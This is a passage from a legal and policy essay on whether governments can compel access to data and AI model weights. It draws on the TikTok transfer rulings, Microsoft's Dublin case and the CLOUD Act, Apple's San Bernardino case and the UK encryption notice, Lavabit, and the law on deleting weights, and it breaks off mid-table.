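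But the regulator had also made mistakes. It had refused to consider a third expert opinion on Chinese law, and it had not explained why Project Clover's pseudonymisation and other privacy measures did not justify milder orders. Mulcahy therefore set aside the corrective orders and sent them back for reconsideration. At the end of June the regulator said it would decide "in the coming period" whether to seek fresh sanctions, according to The News International's *TikTok liability upheld while data transfer ban faces regulatory review* (2026). The Next Web's *Irish court tells regulator to reconsider TikTok’s China data-transfer ban* noted that the transfers could continue in the meantime. McCann FitzGerald's *DPC Annual Report 2025* explains that the court upheld the power to fine but left the amount for later. Mulcahy delivered a separate judgment on the fines on 30 June.

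Nearly five years after the inquiry began, no regulator or court had stopped the transfers. This delay is tolerable, if unsatisfactory, when the data are records of what people watched last month. A court that applied the same reasoning to model weights would have to regard the risk as "temporary", but it could not be temporary if the foreign state copied the weights during the appeal.

### How much risk is acceptable?

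Meta claimed that American law was good enough, and TikTok claimed that Chinese law did not apply. Both companies lost, but neither had claimed that the risk of state access was merely small. Whether a small risk is acceptable is a separate question, which lawyers have argued about since 2020.

Christakis (2024), in *The "Zero Risk" Fallacy*, argues that European regulators have been asking companies to eliminate the risk of foreign access, which neither the GDPR nor common sense requires. He is a French law professor, and two policy groups that favour freer data flows supported the study, although he calls it independent. He proposes making safeguards proportionate to the nature of the data, the likelihood that a government would obtain them, and the harm if it did. His main example is Google Analytics, where he thinks regulators treated ordinary browsing data as if the NSA would certainly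 want them.

He makes two further arguments that are harder to dismiss. First, a social network can't show a European's posts to the world without sending them abroad, so a rule that allowed no risk of foreign state access would make the service illegal. Second, the usual alternative, a cloud company headquartered in Europe, is also exposed, because foreign states decide for themselves whom their laws cover and can enforce an order against any company that has something to lose on their territory.

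The wording of the GDPR supports the strict reading. Other parts of the regulation let companies adjust their precautions to the likelihood and severity of harm, but the chapter on transfers has no such provision and requires that a transfer not undermine the level of protection. The Austrian regulator relied on this difference when it expressly rejected a risk-based approach in its second Google Analytics decision, in April 2022. Christakis replies that the general duty of accountability in Article 24, which does mention risk, also covers transfers. The Irish High Court has since read the transfer rules together with Article 24, but it used that reading to hold that TikTok had to demonstrate its compliance. That leaves open whether a company may show that only a small risk remains and accept it.

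### Rosenthal's spreadsheet

In 2020 David Rosenthal, a Swiss lawyer, published a spreadsheet for estimating the likelihood of "lawful access", meaning a foreign authority's successful legal demand. Many Swiss banks, companies and public bodies have used it. The user lists the successive obstacles a demand would face and estimates how many demands would get past each one.

Here is a simplified version with invented figures. A company expects a foreign authority to want its data once in five years, or 0.2 times a year. It thinks that in half of these cases it could persuade the authority to drop the demand or go through official channels between governments. In nine out of ten of the remaining cases, it thinks the cloud provider could not produce readable data. This gives 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.01, or about a 1 percent chance of access each year. Rosenthal's spreadsheet also calculates how many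 years it would take for access to become probable. At 1 percent a year, the chance reaches 50 percent after about 69 years and 90 percent after about 229.

The Swiss accident insurer Suva, a public body that holds medical information about injured workers, used this method when it decided to move to Microsoft's cloud, and concluded that access by American authorities was very unlikely. In 2022 the Swiss Federal Data Protection and Information Commissioner, Adrian Lobsiger, objected. He doubted that Swiss law, which has transfer rules similar to the EU's, allowed an exporter to rely on a low probability of access. He advised Suva to reassess the move but did not forbid it, and Suva disagreed with him. That year the government of the canton of Zurich adopted Rosenthal's method as its standard for judging such cloud services, so Swiss public bodies had conflicting guidance.

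Rosenthal's strongest point is that everybody estimates probabilities, including people who say they don't. A regulator who lets a hospital send coded data abroad is assuming that the foreign agency probably can't decode it. With a spreadsheet, an assessor at least has to write the assumptions down, so others can dispute them one by one.

The method's weakness is that its final number looks more certain than the estimates behind it. If each of the three estimates above is half the true value, the yearly chance of access is 8 percent instead of 1. If each is twice the true value, the chance is about 0.1 percent. Over ten years, the chance of access is 57 percent in the first case and 1 percent in the second, and the company cannot tell from the spreadsheet which is right. The person who fills it in usually works for an organisation that would like to use the cloud service.

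For low-risk data, Christakis seems to have the better practical argument, though the regulators' argument seems to fit the text of the GDPR's transfer rules better. Those rules weren't written for model weights, so AI developers don't have to interpret them and can ask which way of reasoning would lead to sensible decisions.

### The arithmetic for weights

Suppose the chance that a given host state orders a developer to hand over a copy of its weights is 1 percent a year. This figure and those below are illustrative. The chance of no order in one year is 0.99, so the chance of none in ten years is 0.99 to the tenth power, or about 0.904. The chance of at least one order in ten years is therefore about 9.6 percent.

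| Yearly chance of an order (illustrative) | Chance of at least one order in ten years |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% |
| 1% | 9.6% |
| 5% | 40.1% |
| 10% | 65.1% |

The risk also grows with the number of host states. A developer with copies in three countries, each with a 1 percent yearly chance of issuing an order, has a 26 percent chance of receiving at least one order within ten years. This assumes that the chances are independent and constant, which is doubtful. A war or a sudden jump in what models can do would raise them in every country at once, and a successful first order would probably make a second more likely.

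The same 1 percent means something different for personal data, because a demand can take a single customer's files, while a demand for weights takes the whole model. If a cloud provider with a million customers receives a hundred demands a year, each for one customer's files, the average customer's yearly risk is 0.01 percent. The provider can also improve its safeguards after the first demand to protect the other customers.

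A developer can't reverse the loss either. It can change a stolen password, but a copied model keeps working. The agency can train the safeguards out of its copy, pass it to contractors or allies, and use it to produce training material for other models. The developer also couldn't check a promise to delete the copy. Even the Irish regulator, with its legal powers over TikTok, reported only that TikTok had told it the copies in China had been deleted. Most models lose their value as better ones appear, so a developer might reasonably accept a 1 percent chance of loss each year for an ordinary model but refuse it for one that could help design a pathogen.

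Christakis's own criteria therefore lead to a strict answer for the most capable models. State access may be unlikely, but a state would obviously want the weights, and the harm would be severe and permanent. The criteria do not require zero risk, which a developer can achieve only by deleting its weights or never training the model.

### Why past requests prove little

A company that exports emails can learn something about the risk of state access from past government demands, because large internet companies receive thousands of them and many publish statistics. There is much less history to draw on for model weights, because there are only a few developers of frontier models and governments have wanted what they own for only a few years.

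Suppose that five developers have each operated for four years, a total of 20 developer-years, and none has received an order for its weights. If the true chance of an order were 13.9 percent a year for each developer, this record would occur one time in twenty, so by the usual statistical convention it can't rule out any annual chance up to 13.9 percent. At that rate, a developer would have a 78 percent chance of receiving at least one order in ten years. The record is therefore compatible with both almost no risk and a very large one.

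Secrecy makes the record even weaker, because outsiders cannot distinguish an order that nobody may mention from no order at all. The Board's rule that an absence of requests can never be decisive is even more appropriate for weights than for personal data.

Past cases can also be a poor guide because governments' interests can change without warning. An assessor looking in May 2026 would have found no American order cutting off a developer's foreign users, but the Commerce Department issued one in June. Better evidence comes from laws that could support an order, officials' statements about what they want, and how governments have treated companies with comparable assets, such as telephone networks and encryption keys. This evidence doesn't yield a precise percentage, but it can show whether the risk is rising or falling.

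### What a weight-access assessment would list

A developer could adapt the Board's six steps without any new law. It would mainly have to add its home state, which a transfer assessment leaves out, and cover every kind of demand a state might make, since a state can use or halt a model without taking a copy.

| Entry | What the developer records |
|---|---|
| Copies | Every place where the weights are stored or running, including backups and earlier versions, and everyone who can open them or approve access |
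| States | Every state with power over those places and people, the developer itself, or its cloud providers |
| Powers | The laws under which each state could demand a copy, use on its own terms, a changed model, a halt, or secret access; whether a judge reviews the order, and whether the developer may disclose it |
| Practice | Demands and threats the developer has received, as far as it may say, and those made to similar companies |
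| Consequences | What each state could do with the model, and for how long the model would remain useful or dangerous |
| Safeguards | What each safeguard would prevent if the people who hold the weights obeyed the order |
| Decision | A range for the risk with the assumptions behind it, the level at which the developer would move or delete the weights, and the name of the executive who approved it |
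| Reassessment | Events that require a new assessment, such as a new data centre, a change of law, a more capable model or a first demand |

The entry for copies comes first because of TikTok's experience. A developer's weights can end up on a test server or in an old backup that no one remembers. The entry for safeguards would prevent the most common mistake in both Irish cases, which was to count measures that work against intruders as protection against a government that can give orders to the staff.

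The developer should set a threshold for the decision entry in advance. Otherwise it can call any result acceptable, and a company that has already built a data centre in a country will rarely conclude that doing so was a mistake. The developer should also plan how to act on the result before an order arrives, because moving or deleting weights afterwards may be illegal.

A developer could assess a second model of the same size in the same data centre with little extra work, because the Board allows exporters to reuse an assessment for similar transfers. The assessment would be harder for a small developer that rents everything from a cloud provider and can't find out who has access to the servers. Christakis asks for simpler tools for small exporters, and small developers would need them too. A cloud provider could answer the questions about its own sites once for all its customers.

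### Who could review it?

The High Court's ruling on TikTok makes review easier than it may seem. If a reviewer only has to find gaps, it doesn't need its own experts on the surveillance law of every country. The reviewer can ask why the assessment lists a data centre but not the state it stands in, or why the assessment treats the lack of past orders as proof.

The company's board could do this first, especially if investors don't appoint all its directors. Outside auditors could go further by visiting the sites and comparing the list of copies with what is on the servers. But the developer pays them, and an audit firm based in the same country may be as reluctant as the developer to call its own government a threat.

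The EU's AI Office would be a more independent reviewer for American and Chinese developers. Companies that have signed the European Code already give it documents on their security, and it could ask them to cover state access too. Much like the Irish regulator with TikTok, it would be reviewing a foreign government's powers from outside. It would be a poor judge of the risk from the EU's own member states, so a French developer would need a reviewer elsewhere. If an American developer made the assessment part of its published safety framework, California's rule against false statements about that framework would also cover the assessment.

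Whoever reviews it, the complete document is a guide to stealing or seizing the weights, because it lists the locations, the people with access and the weak points. The host state could demand it with an ordinary subpoena. The developer could publish a summary and let reviewers read the full text on its premises without taking copies, which would keep it from thieves but not from a court. A developer subject to a secrecy order would also have to leave part of the entry on practice blank, and reviewers should treat that blank as unknown, not as zero.

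## Microsoft's European cloud: local storage under a foreign provider

Many European customers have tried to avoid American orders by asking their cloud provider to keep their data in Europe. Microsoft agreed, and in 2025 it completed its EU Data Boundary, a programme for storing and processing European customers' data within the EU and a few neighbouring countries. This keeps the data off the undersea cables that the NSA taps, but an American court can still order Microsoft's head office to produce the data, because the company can retrieve a file from Dublin or Paris as easily as from Virginia. Microsoft fought such an order for more than four years, until Congress changed the law.

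### The Dublin emails

In December 2013, federal agents investigating drug trafficking obtained a warrant for a Microsoft customer's emails under the Stored Communications Act, a 1986 law on when the government may obtain messages from the companies that hold them. According to Justia's summary of *United States v. Microsoft Corp* (2018), the emails were in Microsoft's data centre in Dublin, and the company asked the court to quash the part of the warrant covering them. The court refused and held Microsoft in civil contempt.

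Both sides agreed that Microsoft's staff in the United States could retrieve the emails without help from anyone in Ireland, but they disagreed about where the search would take place. The government argued that Microsoft would disclose the emails in the United States, so the warrant had no foreign effect. Microsoft replied that the invasion of privacy would happen in Dublin, where the company would have to copy its customer's messages. American courts presume that a statute doesn't apply abroad unless Congress indicates otherwise, and Congress had not done so when it passed this one in 1986. The federal appeals court in New York sided with Microsoft in July 2016.

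Under that ruling, an American drug dealer could put his emails beyond the reach of a warrant by claiming to live in Ireland. Microsoft chose a data centre according to the country that customers entered when they signed up, and it didn't check their answers. The government could still use a mutual legal assistance treaty, under which one state asks another to collect evidence. *Defining the Scope of “Possession, Custody, or Control” for Privacy Issues* (Hemmings, Srinivasan and Swire, 2020) traces the first American treaty of this kind to 1977, when criminals were hiding money behind Swiss banking secrecy. Such requests are slow, and investigators now routinely need electronic evidence from abroad.

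Microsoft had reason to worry that if an American court could order it to hand over emails stored in Dublin, a Chinese court could order a company's staff in Beijing to retrieve emails stored in the United States. Ireland's data protection regulator later had a similar concern about TikTok.

The Supreme Court heard the case in February 2018 but never ruled on its merits. On 23 March Congress passed the Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data Act, or CLOUD Act, which Microsoft and other technology companies had publicly supported. The government obtained a new warrant under the Act, and on 17 April the U.S. Supreme Court (2018) declared the old dispute moot.

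### Possession, custody or control

Under the CLOUD Act, a provider must disclose data in its "possession, custody, or control", whether the data are inside or outside the United States. A company has possession of a file on its own disks and custody of a file it keeps for somebody else. Control is harder to define. Some American courts ask whether the company has a legal right to obtain the file, while others ask whether the company could obtain the file in practice.

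An American parent with a wholly owned European subsidiary will probably fail both tests, since it can instruct the subsidiary and its engineers can often log in to the subsidiary's servers. A European parent with an American subsidiary is better placed, because a subsidiary usually can't demand its parent's files. But European ownership is not a complete defence. According to a paper from the French Assemblée nationale, the Act also covers American subsidiaries of foreign companies.

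The U.S. Department of Justice says the Act gave investigators no new authority to acquire data and only restored the practice that existed before the 2016 ruling. It also points out that the Budapest Convention, an international treaty on cybercrime, requires every member to have a similar power. The EU adopted its own version, the e-evidence regulation, in 2023. It lets a court or prosecutor in one member state order a cloud provider to produce data regardless of where the data are stored. A developer that moves its weights out of a country therefore gains little if its cloud provider still does business there.

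To obtain the contents of a file, American investigators normally need a warrant from a judge, who must find probable cause to believe that the file holds evidence of a crime. In *Proposition de loi relative à la sécurisation des marchés publics numériques*, a report for the French Senate's law committee, Richard (2025) contrasts this with surveillance under Section 702, which requires no warrant.

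The provider can also object to an order that conflicts with foreign law. According to the law firm Shearman, the CLOUD Act gives it 14 days to ask the court to modify or cancel the order, but only if the customer is neither American nor resident in the United States and disclosure would risk breaking the law of a country that has signed a CLOUD Act agreement with Washington. Britain and Australia were the first to sign, while talks with the EU, which opened in 2019, have been slow. For other countries, the provider has to rely on comity, an older and vaguer principle that courts should give weight to the interests of foreign states.

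### What Microsoft told the French parliament

On 10 June 2025, a French Senate committee investigating public purchasing questioned Microsoft France under oath. The company hosted the Health Data Hub, a French national collection of health data for research. The senators asked it to guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to foreign authorities without French authorities' consent. Anton Carniaux, the company's director of public and legal affairs, replied, "No, I cannot guarantee that." The committee's summary of its findings, *Urgent action required to avoid going off the rails*, includes his answer.

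According to the trade publication PPC Land, Carniaux also testified that Microsoft promised its customers by contract to resist requests that were not well founded. His colleague Pierre Lagarde said that European customers' data had stayed in the EU since January 2025, also under a contractual guarantee. Both promises are useful, but neither covers a well-founded American order. The French AI publication ActuIA reports that Carniaux also said Microsoft had not handed over the data of any European company or public body since it began publishing transparency reports in 2013.

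The National Assembly held its own inquiry the following year, chaired by Philippe Latombe, who is challenging the EU-US Data Privacy Framework in court. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 44* (2026), the official record of a hearing on 13 May, contains sworn answers from Microsoft, Amazon and Google.

Corine de Bilbao, the president of Microsoft France, said that Microsoft had never disclosed a European public administration's data and had disclosed a private company's data once in the past three years. She didn't say where that company was based. If it was European, either the disclosure came after Carniaux testified or his statement was wrong. Amazon's representative said that no request, including secret ones, had led his company to give the US government data belonging to businesses or governments outside the United States. Google's representative said that American law did not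 let him be so exact about intelligence demands, for which Google publishes a range of 0 to 500. Latombe did not understand how the other companies could be so exact.

The figures are plausible for criminal cases. Investigators who want a company's files can usually ask the company, and the Justice Department has advised prosecutors since 2017 to do so where practical. But the figures count only disclosures, so they don't show how many orders arrived. Cyrielle Chatelain, who wrote the inquiry's report, asked repeatedly whether a company must hand over data once a judge has upheld an order. Only Google's representative said plainly that his company cooperated with judges wherever it operated.

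### Promises, local owners and customers' keys

In April 2025 Microsoft announced a set of European digital commitments. Its president, Brad Smith, pledged to fight any US government order to halt its European data centres (Associated Press, *Microsoft Pledges to Protect European Operations and Unveils Data Center Expansion*, 2025). If Microsoft lost, European partners could keep the service running from copies of its code stored in Switzerland.

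The Dublin case suggests that a promise to litigate can delay a government order for years. Microsoft accepted a finding of contempt, won on appeal and kept the emails from the government for over four years. An AI model would lose most of its commercial value in that time. But Microsoft had a good legal argument, which Congress has since removed, and a court might not suspend the next order while the company appeals. An order can also override a contract. Amazon promises twelve months' notice before it ends any service in its European Sovereign Cloud, a separate network with European staff that opened in January 2026. Chatelain (2026), in *Les dépendances structurelles et les vulnérabilités systémiques dans le secteur du numérique*, warns that this clause might be invalid if it obstructed a presidential order. She also argues that European staff don't free the service from American orders,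 since Amazon still owns it.

To address this, France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, awards a certificate called SecNumCloud to providers that meet its security rules and are immune to foreign laws of this kind. The provider must have its headquarters in the EU, and shareholders from outside the EU may hold no more than 24 percent each and 39 percent together. S3NS, which belongs to the French defence company Thales, received the certificate in December 2025 for a cloud that runs on Google's technology. Google has a non-voting observer on S3NS's board. Bleu, a joint venture of Orange and Capgemini, offers Microsoft's services on machines with no physical connection to Microsoft's own cloud.

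If Microsoft really cannot log in to Bleu's machines, it has no possession, custody or control of the files there, and a warrant served on Microsoft should not reach them. The Senate committee nevertheless rejected Bleu as a solution because American suppliers could cut off the technology. Chatelain likewise notes that SecNumCloud requires a certified provider to be able to run its service without outside help, but doesn't guarantee that it will keep receiving software updates. Certified services also cost 25 to 40 percent more than a provider's ordinary ones, according to an estimate Richard cites. In April 2026 France chose a domestic company, Scaleway, to host the Health Data Hub in place of Microsoft, as PYMNTS's *France Moves Health Data Hub to Domestic Cloud Provider* (2026) reported.

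A European owner may also obey the American government even when it has no legal power over the transaction. Chatelain describes the case of Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court whom the United States has sanctioned. He testified that two French insurance companies had stopped reimbursing his medical expenses, although the treatment took place in Europe, the payments were not in dollars and nobody involved was American. He thought they were protecting their American business. A French cloud company with American customers could easily do the same.

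The third remedy is for the customer to keep the encryption keys. De Bilbao said that Microsoft cannot supply readable data when the keys are in the customer's vault. As with the European regulators' encrypted backup, this works only while Microsoft stores the data without having to read them, and it does not protect against an order to stop the service.

| Remedy | American order for a copy | American order to halt the service | French order |
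|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's promise to litigate | Delays disclosure, sometimes prevents it | Delays the halt if a court suspends the order | Delays disclosure at most |
| SecNumCloud operator | Blocks it if the American supplier has no access | Service continues until it needs updates | No protection |
| Keys held by the customer | Protects stored files, but not files in use | No protection | No protection if the customer is in France |

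A developer could combine the last two by storing encrypted weights with a SecNumCloud operator and keeping the key. This would protect the weights well against the United States but hardly at all against France, which is the largest shareholder in Thales.

### Would a warrant reach model weights?

Suppose a French developer keeps its secret weights in a Microsoft data centre outside Paris. No court seems to have ruled publicly on whether the CLOUD Act covers model weights, so the answer depends on the wording of the 1986 law that the Act amended. That law applies to the contents of electronic communications, defined broadly enough to include data of any nature sent over a network. It also covers files that customers send to a public computing service for storage or processing. Weights that a developer uploads to rented servers fit this description fairly well.

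The law arguably covers weights that a developer trained on Microsoft's servers and never uploaded, because it extends to what a service creates by processing a customer's data. A developer with a data centre built for it alone has a stronger argument that the law doesn't apply, since the law concerns services offered to the public. If that argument succeeded, investigators would have to use an ordinary search warrant or a subpoena, which is an order to produce documents or other evidence.

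The need for a suspected crime is a greater obstacle. A prosecutor who thinks only that a model would be useful to the Pentagon has no crime to describe to the judge. But an investigator could show that the weights themselves are evidence if a competitor accused the developer of copying its model, if the government suspected the developer of training on chips smuggled past export controls, or if a thief put stolen weights in storage rented from Microsoft.

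This leaves some room for pretexts. The judge hears only the government's side before issuing the warrant, and American courts generally don't examine an investigator's motives if the objective grounds are sufficient. Microsoft could contest the warrant, but it might know little about the investigation, and a secrecy order could prevent it from asking the developer.

The location of an American developer's cloud hardly matters, because the developer itself possesses the weights. A grand jury, which decides whether to bring criminal charges, can subpoena them without probable cause, though the developer can ask a judge to quash an unreasonable subpoena.

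### Evidence and use

A warrant allows the government to copy a file and search it for evidence of a particular crime. An expert may have to run the model to do this, for instance to see whether it reproduces text from a competitor's confidential documents. Using the model on intelligence reports would be unrelated to the search, so the government would need another legal basis, such as a contract or a power to compel supply for national defence.

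Cloud companies' assurances about the CLOUD Act are therefore irrelevant if a government wants to use a model. De Bilbao stressed that the Act requires a judge and evidence of a serious crime, which should reassure a company worried about its emails. But those requirements don't protect an AI developer from other laws that let the government demand a service without suspecting anyone of a crime.

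The developer would have some remedies if investigators misused a seized copy. It could ask the court to order the return of its property, although prosecutors can usually keep what they need until the case ends. It might also claim compensation. In Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court held that trade secrets are property and that the government may owe compensation if it uses them after promising confidentiality. Files seized as evidence come with no such promise, so the claim would be harder to win. Even if the claim succeeded, the developer would probably receive money, and the government could keep using the model.

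These remedies also depend on the developer finding out, which is unlikely once an agency runs its own copy. The distinction between evidence and use therefore restrains a government that wants to use a model openly, with budgets and contracts others can inspect, much more than one that wants to use it in secret.

A developer's best chance is to persuade the judge that investigators don't need a copy. In 2024, OpenAI let lawyers for authors suing it over copyright inspect its training data on a computer without internet access at its San Francisco office. A prosecutor would be less willing to examine evidence on a suspect's premises, but the court could appoint a neutral expert to do it. In a theft case, Microsoft could calculate a hash of the stored file, a short string of characters that is practically unique to its contents, and compare it with the hash of the stolen model. A match would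 prove that the files are identical without anyone handing over the weights. If the thief has changed even one number in the file, the method fails and an expert would have to compare the models themselves.

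## Apple and Lavabit: when the state orders the product changed or the key handed over

Microsoft cannot hand over readable files if only the customer has the key. Apple offers ordinary users similar protection. An iPhone encrypts its contents with a key that depends on the owner's passcode, which Apple doesn't know. Advanced Data Protection, an optional iCloud setting, keeps the keys to most of a user's files on the user's own devices. A warrant can't make a company produce what it doesn't have, so the United States and Britain both demanded that Apple change its products. An American court forced Lavabit, a small email company, to surrender a key it held.

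### One phone in San Bernardino

On 2 December 2015 Syed Rizwan Farook and his wife killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, and later died in a shootout with police. The FBI recovered an iPhone that Farook's employer, the county, had issued to him. The FBI had a warrant and the county's consent, but not the passcode. Guessing it would be slow and risky, because the phone imposed increasing delays after wrong guesses and might have been set to destroy the key to its data after ten.

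The FBI asked a court to make Apple write a special version of the iPhone's operating system for this one device. It would switch off the automatic erasure, remove the added delays and let a computer enter the guesses. Each guess would then take about 80 milliseconds, so a computer could try all 10,000 four-digit codes in about 13 minutes and all million six-digit codes in about 22 hours, without Apple having to break the encryption. Only Apple could supply this version, because iPhones accept only system software that carries Apple's cryptographic signature.

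The government relied on the All Writs Act of 1789, which lets federal courts issue orders "necessary or appropriate" to support their jurisdiction if the orders fit "the usages and principles of law". In 1977 the U.S. Supreme Court had used it to make a telephone company help the FBI record the numbers a suspect dialled. The Court considered how closely the company was connected to the matter, how heavy the burden was, and whether the investigators needed the company's help.

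Magistrate Judge Sheri Pym granted the FBI's request on 16 February 2016. Apple asked her to withdraw the order, estimating that the work would take six to ten employees two to four weeks. It argued that Congress had never authorised such a demand and that forcing it to write code violated its freedom of speech. It also warned that other prosecutors and foreign governments would want the same software. The FBI answered that the order concerned a single phone and that Apple could keep the software on its own premises.

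Less than two weeks later, Magistrate Judge James Orenstein refused a similar request in Brooklyn. The phone belonged to Jun Feng, who had already pleaded guilty to a drug offence. It ran older software, so Apple could extract some data without writing anything new, as it had done for the government at least 70 times. Orenstein still refused because, in his view, the Act fills gaps in the law but doesn't let courts give the government a power that Congress has considered and declined to grant.

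Neither magistrate's decision bound other courts, and no higher court reviewed either one. On 21 March, the day before the San Bernardino hearing, the government asked for a postponement because an outside party had shown it a possible way into the phone. A week later it said it had the data and no longer needed Apple. It dropped its appeal in the Brooklyn case in April, after someone supplied the passcode.

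American courts have therefore not settled whether they can order a company to write software against its own security. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025) argues, in the context of AI, that making cloud companies build decryption tools would be compelled speech, which the First Amendment forbids. The argument is plausible but untested, and a court could treat such software as a tool rather than an expression of opinion. Orenstein's argument is easier to apply, but it only works until the legislature grants the power, as the British Parliament had by the end of 2016.

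### The British notice

Under the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016*, Britain's interior minister, the Home Secretary, can send a company a technical capability notice requiring it to maintain the ability to help with warrants. This can include removing encryption that the company itself applied (Part 9). The Home Secretary must first consult the company and consider cost and feasibility, and a senior judge must approve the decision. The company may not reveal that the notice exists without permission. Investigators still need a warrant or other authorisation to see anyone's data.

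Apple's usual answer to a warrant, that it has no key, doesn't work against such a notice. A company normally has to take only reasonably practicable steps to carry out a warrant, but under section 43 those steps include everything it could have done if it had obeyed the notice. Someone who knowingly fails to carry out an interception warrant can go to prison for up to two years.

The Home Secretary reportedly served such a notice on Apple in January 2025. The *Washington Post* made it public on 7 February, reporting that the British government wanted a blanket ability to view fully encrypted material, including that of users in other countries (Singh and Johnson 2025, *Apple Inc v Secretary of State for the Home Department*).

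Apple stopped offering Advanced Data Protection to new British users later that month and gave no reason in its announcement. Without the feature, Apple has the keys to ten kinds of their data, including backups, photos and notes. Fifteen other kinds, including saved passwords and health data, remain encrypted so that Apple cannot read them, as do iMessage conversations. Apple also said it could not switch the feature off for people who already had it. They would have to do so themselves, within a period it had yet to announce, to keep their accounts.

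By withdrawing the feature, Apple gave the British government much of what it wanted in Britain. Martin (2026) concludes in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* that Apple appears in effect to have complied for British users. But users elsewhere kept their encryption, and if the government demanded access to their data, Apple had not provided it.

The American government then intervened, and on 19 August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop the demand. On 1 October the *Financial Times* reported that the Home Office had issued a new order in September. Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple’s appeal against Home Office backdoor* says the new order covered only British users. The Act expressly allows the Home Secretary to issue a new notice after revoking an old one. On 6 October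 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court that hears surveillance cases, dismissed Apple's legal challenge because circumstances had changed.

Diplomatic pressure did more for Apple's customers outside Britain than any court judgment had, but it did nothing for those in Britain. Apple had a powerful ally because its home government objected to a foreign state's order. An American AI developer resisting Washington would have to look for such an ally abroad.

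### What the tribunal has decided

The Home Office initially wanted the tribunal to hear Apple's challenge without telling the public about the hearing. Singh and Johnson called this "a truly extraordinary step" and refused. In April 2025 they also disclosed that Apple was the claimant and what the case was about. Privacy International and Liberty, two campaign groups, brought their own claim, and Apple started a new claim in July 2026.

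On 19 November 2026 the tribunal's judges, Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026), confirmed that the government had given Apple a notice. The Home Office had argued that even confirming this would damage national security. It said it had investigated the newspaper reports and found no government source, but Administrative Court Blog's *Hoisting the flag while briefing the press* (2026) notes that it gave no details of the investigation. The judges inferred that the government had authorised the press briefings, so hostile states would learn little new from confirmation, according to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026).

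As of December 2026, the contents of the notice are still secret. The tribunal has not decided whether the notice is lawful and expects to hear that question in the first half of 2027. As of 21 November, new British users still couldn't turn on Advanced Data Protection, and Apple had set no deadline for existing ones. A notice lapses after two years unless the Home Secretary renews it or adds requirements, so one issued in September 2025 could expire within months of the hearing.

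Martin reports the government's argument that a judge can authorise a search of a criminal's home, post or car, and that online data should be no different. The government adds that elected governments and judges should make such decisions, not companies. But a warrant to search one house doesn't weaken the locks on the others. Still, Apple already holds the keys to ordinary iCloud backups and most customers accept this, so it is hard to call the same arrangement intolerable when a law requires it. The better objection is that criminals and foreign spies can steal keys that Apple would otherwise not have.

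### Lavabit's key

Lavabit was an email service run by Ladar Levison in Texas. EFF, a digital rights group that supported it in court, says it had 400,000 customers. In June 2013 the FBI obtained an order to record whom one of them, Edward Snowden, was communicating with, but not the text of the messages. Lavabit used the same private key to encrypt its connections with all its customers, so the FBI demanded the key.

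Levison offered to collect the one customer's data himself, for a fee. Prosecutors refused and obtained a warrant for the key, which he delivered on paper in tiny type. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. Lavabit* records that the judge fined him $5,000 a day until he supplied an electronic copy. He did so on 7 August and shut the service down the same day. NBC News reported that a prosecutor suggested to his lawyer that the closure might have violated the court's order, but nobody charged him.

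An appeals court upheld the contempt ruling in April 2014. It didn't decide whether the government may demand a company's master key, because Levison had not properly raised that argument in the lower court, as Just Security's *Fourth Circuit Upholds Contempt Against Lavabit* explains. He had handled much of the early dispute without a lawyer. A developer that wants a court to settle the equivalent question for model weights needs to make its full argument in the lower court, probably in secret and within a few days.

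Levison protected his customers' future messages by closing Lavabit, since no more mail passed through it. A developer that closed after surrendering the key to its weights would already have lost the whole model, so it would have to resist before handing over the key.

### Can a developer make itself unable to comply?

Apple can leave the keys with its users because each user needs only their own data. An AI developer can't do the same with its weights, because all its customers use the same ones and the developer has to run them. The nearest equivalent is a system that runs the model but gives no employee a way to export it. Sealed hardware, covered in a later section, is an attempt to build such a system.

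If a developer with such a system were ordered to hand over a copy of its model, its engineers could truthfully say that they could not make one. The government could then try to make them build an export function, as the FBI tried with Apple, or look for a flaw in the system, as it eventually did with Farook's phone. It could also demand that the developer store its next model differently. The design would still delay the government, and a judge would have to consider a demand to rebuild the system instead of a request for a file. But the developer would also have to give up its own ability to install new software, or it could be ordered to undo the protection.

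An export function would also weaken the promise to keep thieves out, since anyone who bribed the right engineer or stole the right credentials could use it. This objection is stronger for model weights than for iCloud, because a single theft exposes the whole model.

The British Act may reach some AI companies because it applies to telecommunications operators, a term broad enough to cover many online services, perhaps including a chatbot. A technical capability notice is meant to help carry out warrants, so it would suit a demand for a user's conversations better than one for the weights. The same part of the Act provides for national security notices, which can require an operator in Britain to provide services that help an intelligence agency work more effectively. The government might use such a notice to demand access to a model, though not if the main purpose is to obtain something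 that requires a warrant. No such notice to an AI developer has been publicly reported.

The Act also restricts redesigns. A company that asks the Home Secretary to review a notice doesn't have to comply in the meantime, but it must not make changes that reduce its ability to help investigators. The Home Secretary can also require a company that has already assisted with warrants to report specified changes in advance. A developer should therefore build its protections before it receives a notice.

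### Closing the service or deleting the weights

A company that cannot resist an order can stop offering what the state wants to exploit. This works against a state that wants to use a model, but it suits one that wants to cut off supply, as the United States did in June 2026. Apple could drop one optional feature in one country without giving up its business, but a developer that closed its only important model probably could not. The weights would also still be on the developer's disks, and a court could order their seizure.

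Deletion also removes the weights, and American companies can normally delete their own files. But under federal law, anyone who destroys property to stop agents from lawfully seizing it faces up to five years in prison, whether they act before, during or after the search. Destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation carries up to 20 years, even if the investigation hasn't started. The same provision covers the "proper administration" of matters within a federal agency's jurisdiction, so it might also apply to a demand unrelated to crime.

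Two U.S. Supreme Court cases limit these offences. In Arthur Andersen v. United States (2005), the Court overturned the conviction of an accounting firm whose staff had shredded papers about its client Enron, because the trial judge had not required the jury to find that the firm knew it was doing wrong. The Court added that managers may ordinarily tell staff to follow a valid document retention policy, even one that calls for destroying documents. In Yates v. United States (2015), it held that a fisherman who threw undersized fish overboard had not broken the 20-year law, which covers only objects that record or preserve information. That would almost certainly include a disk of model weights.

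The table shows how the position of an American developer would probably change with the timing and the kind of order.

| When the developer acts | Closing the service | Deleting every copy |
|---|---|---|
| Before it expects any demand | Lawful, though customers may sue | Lawful unless a contract or lawsuit requires it to keep the weights |
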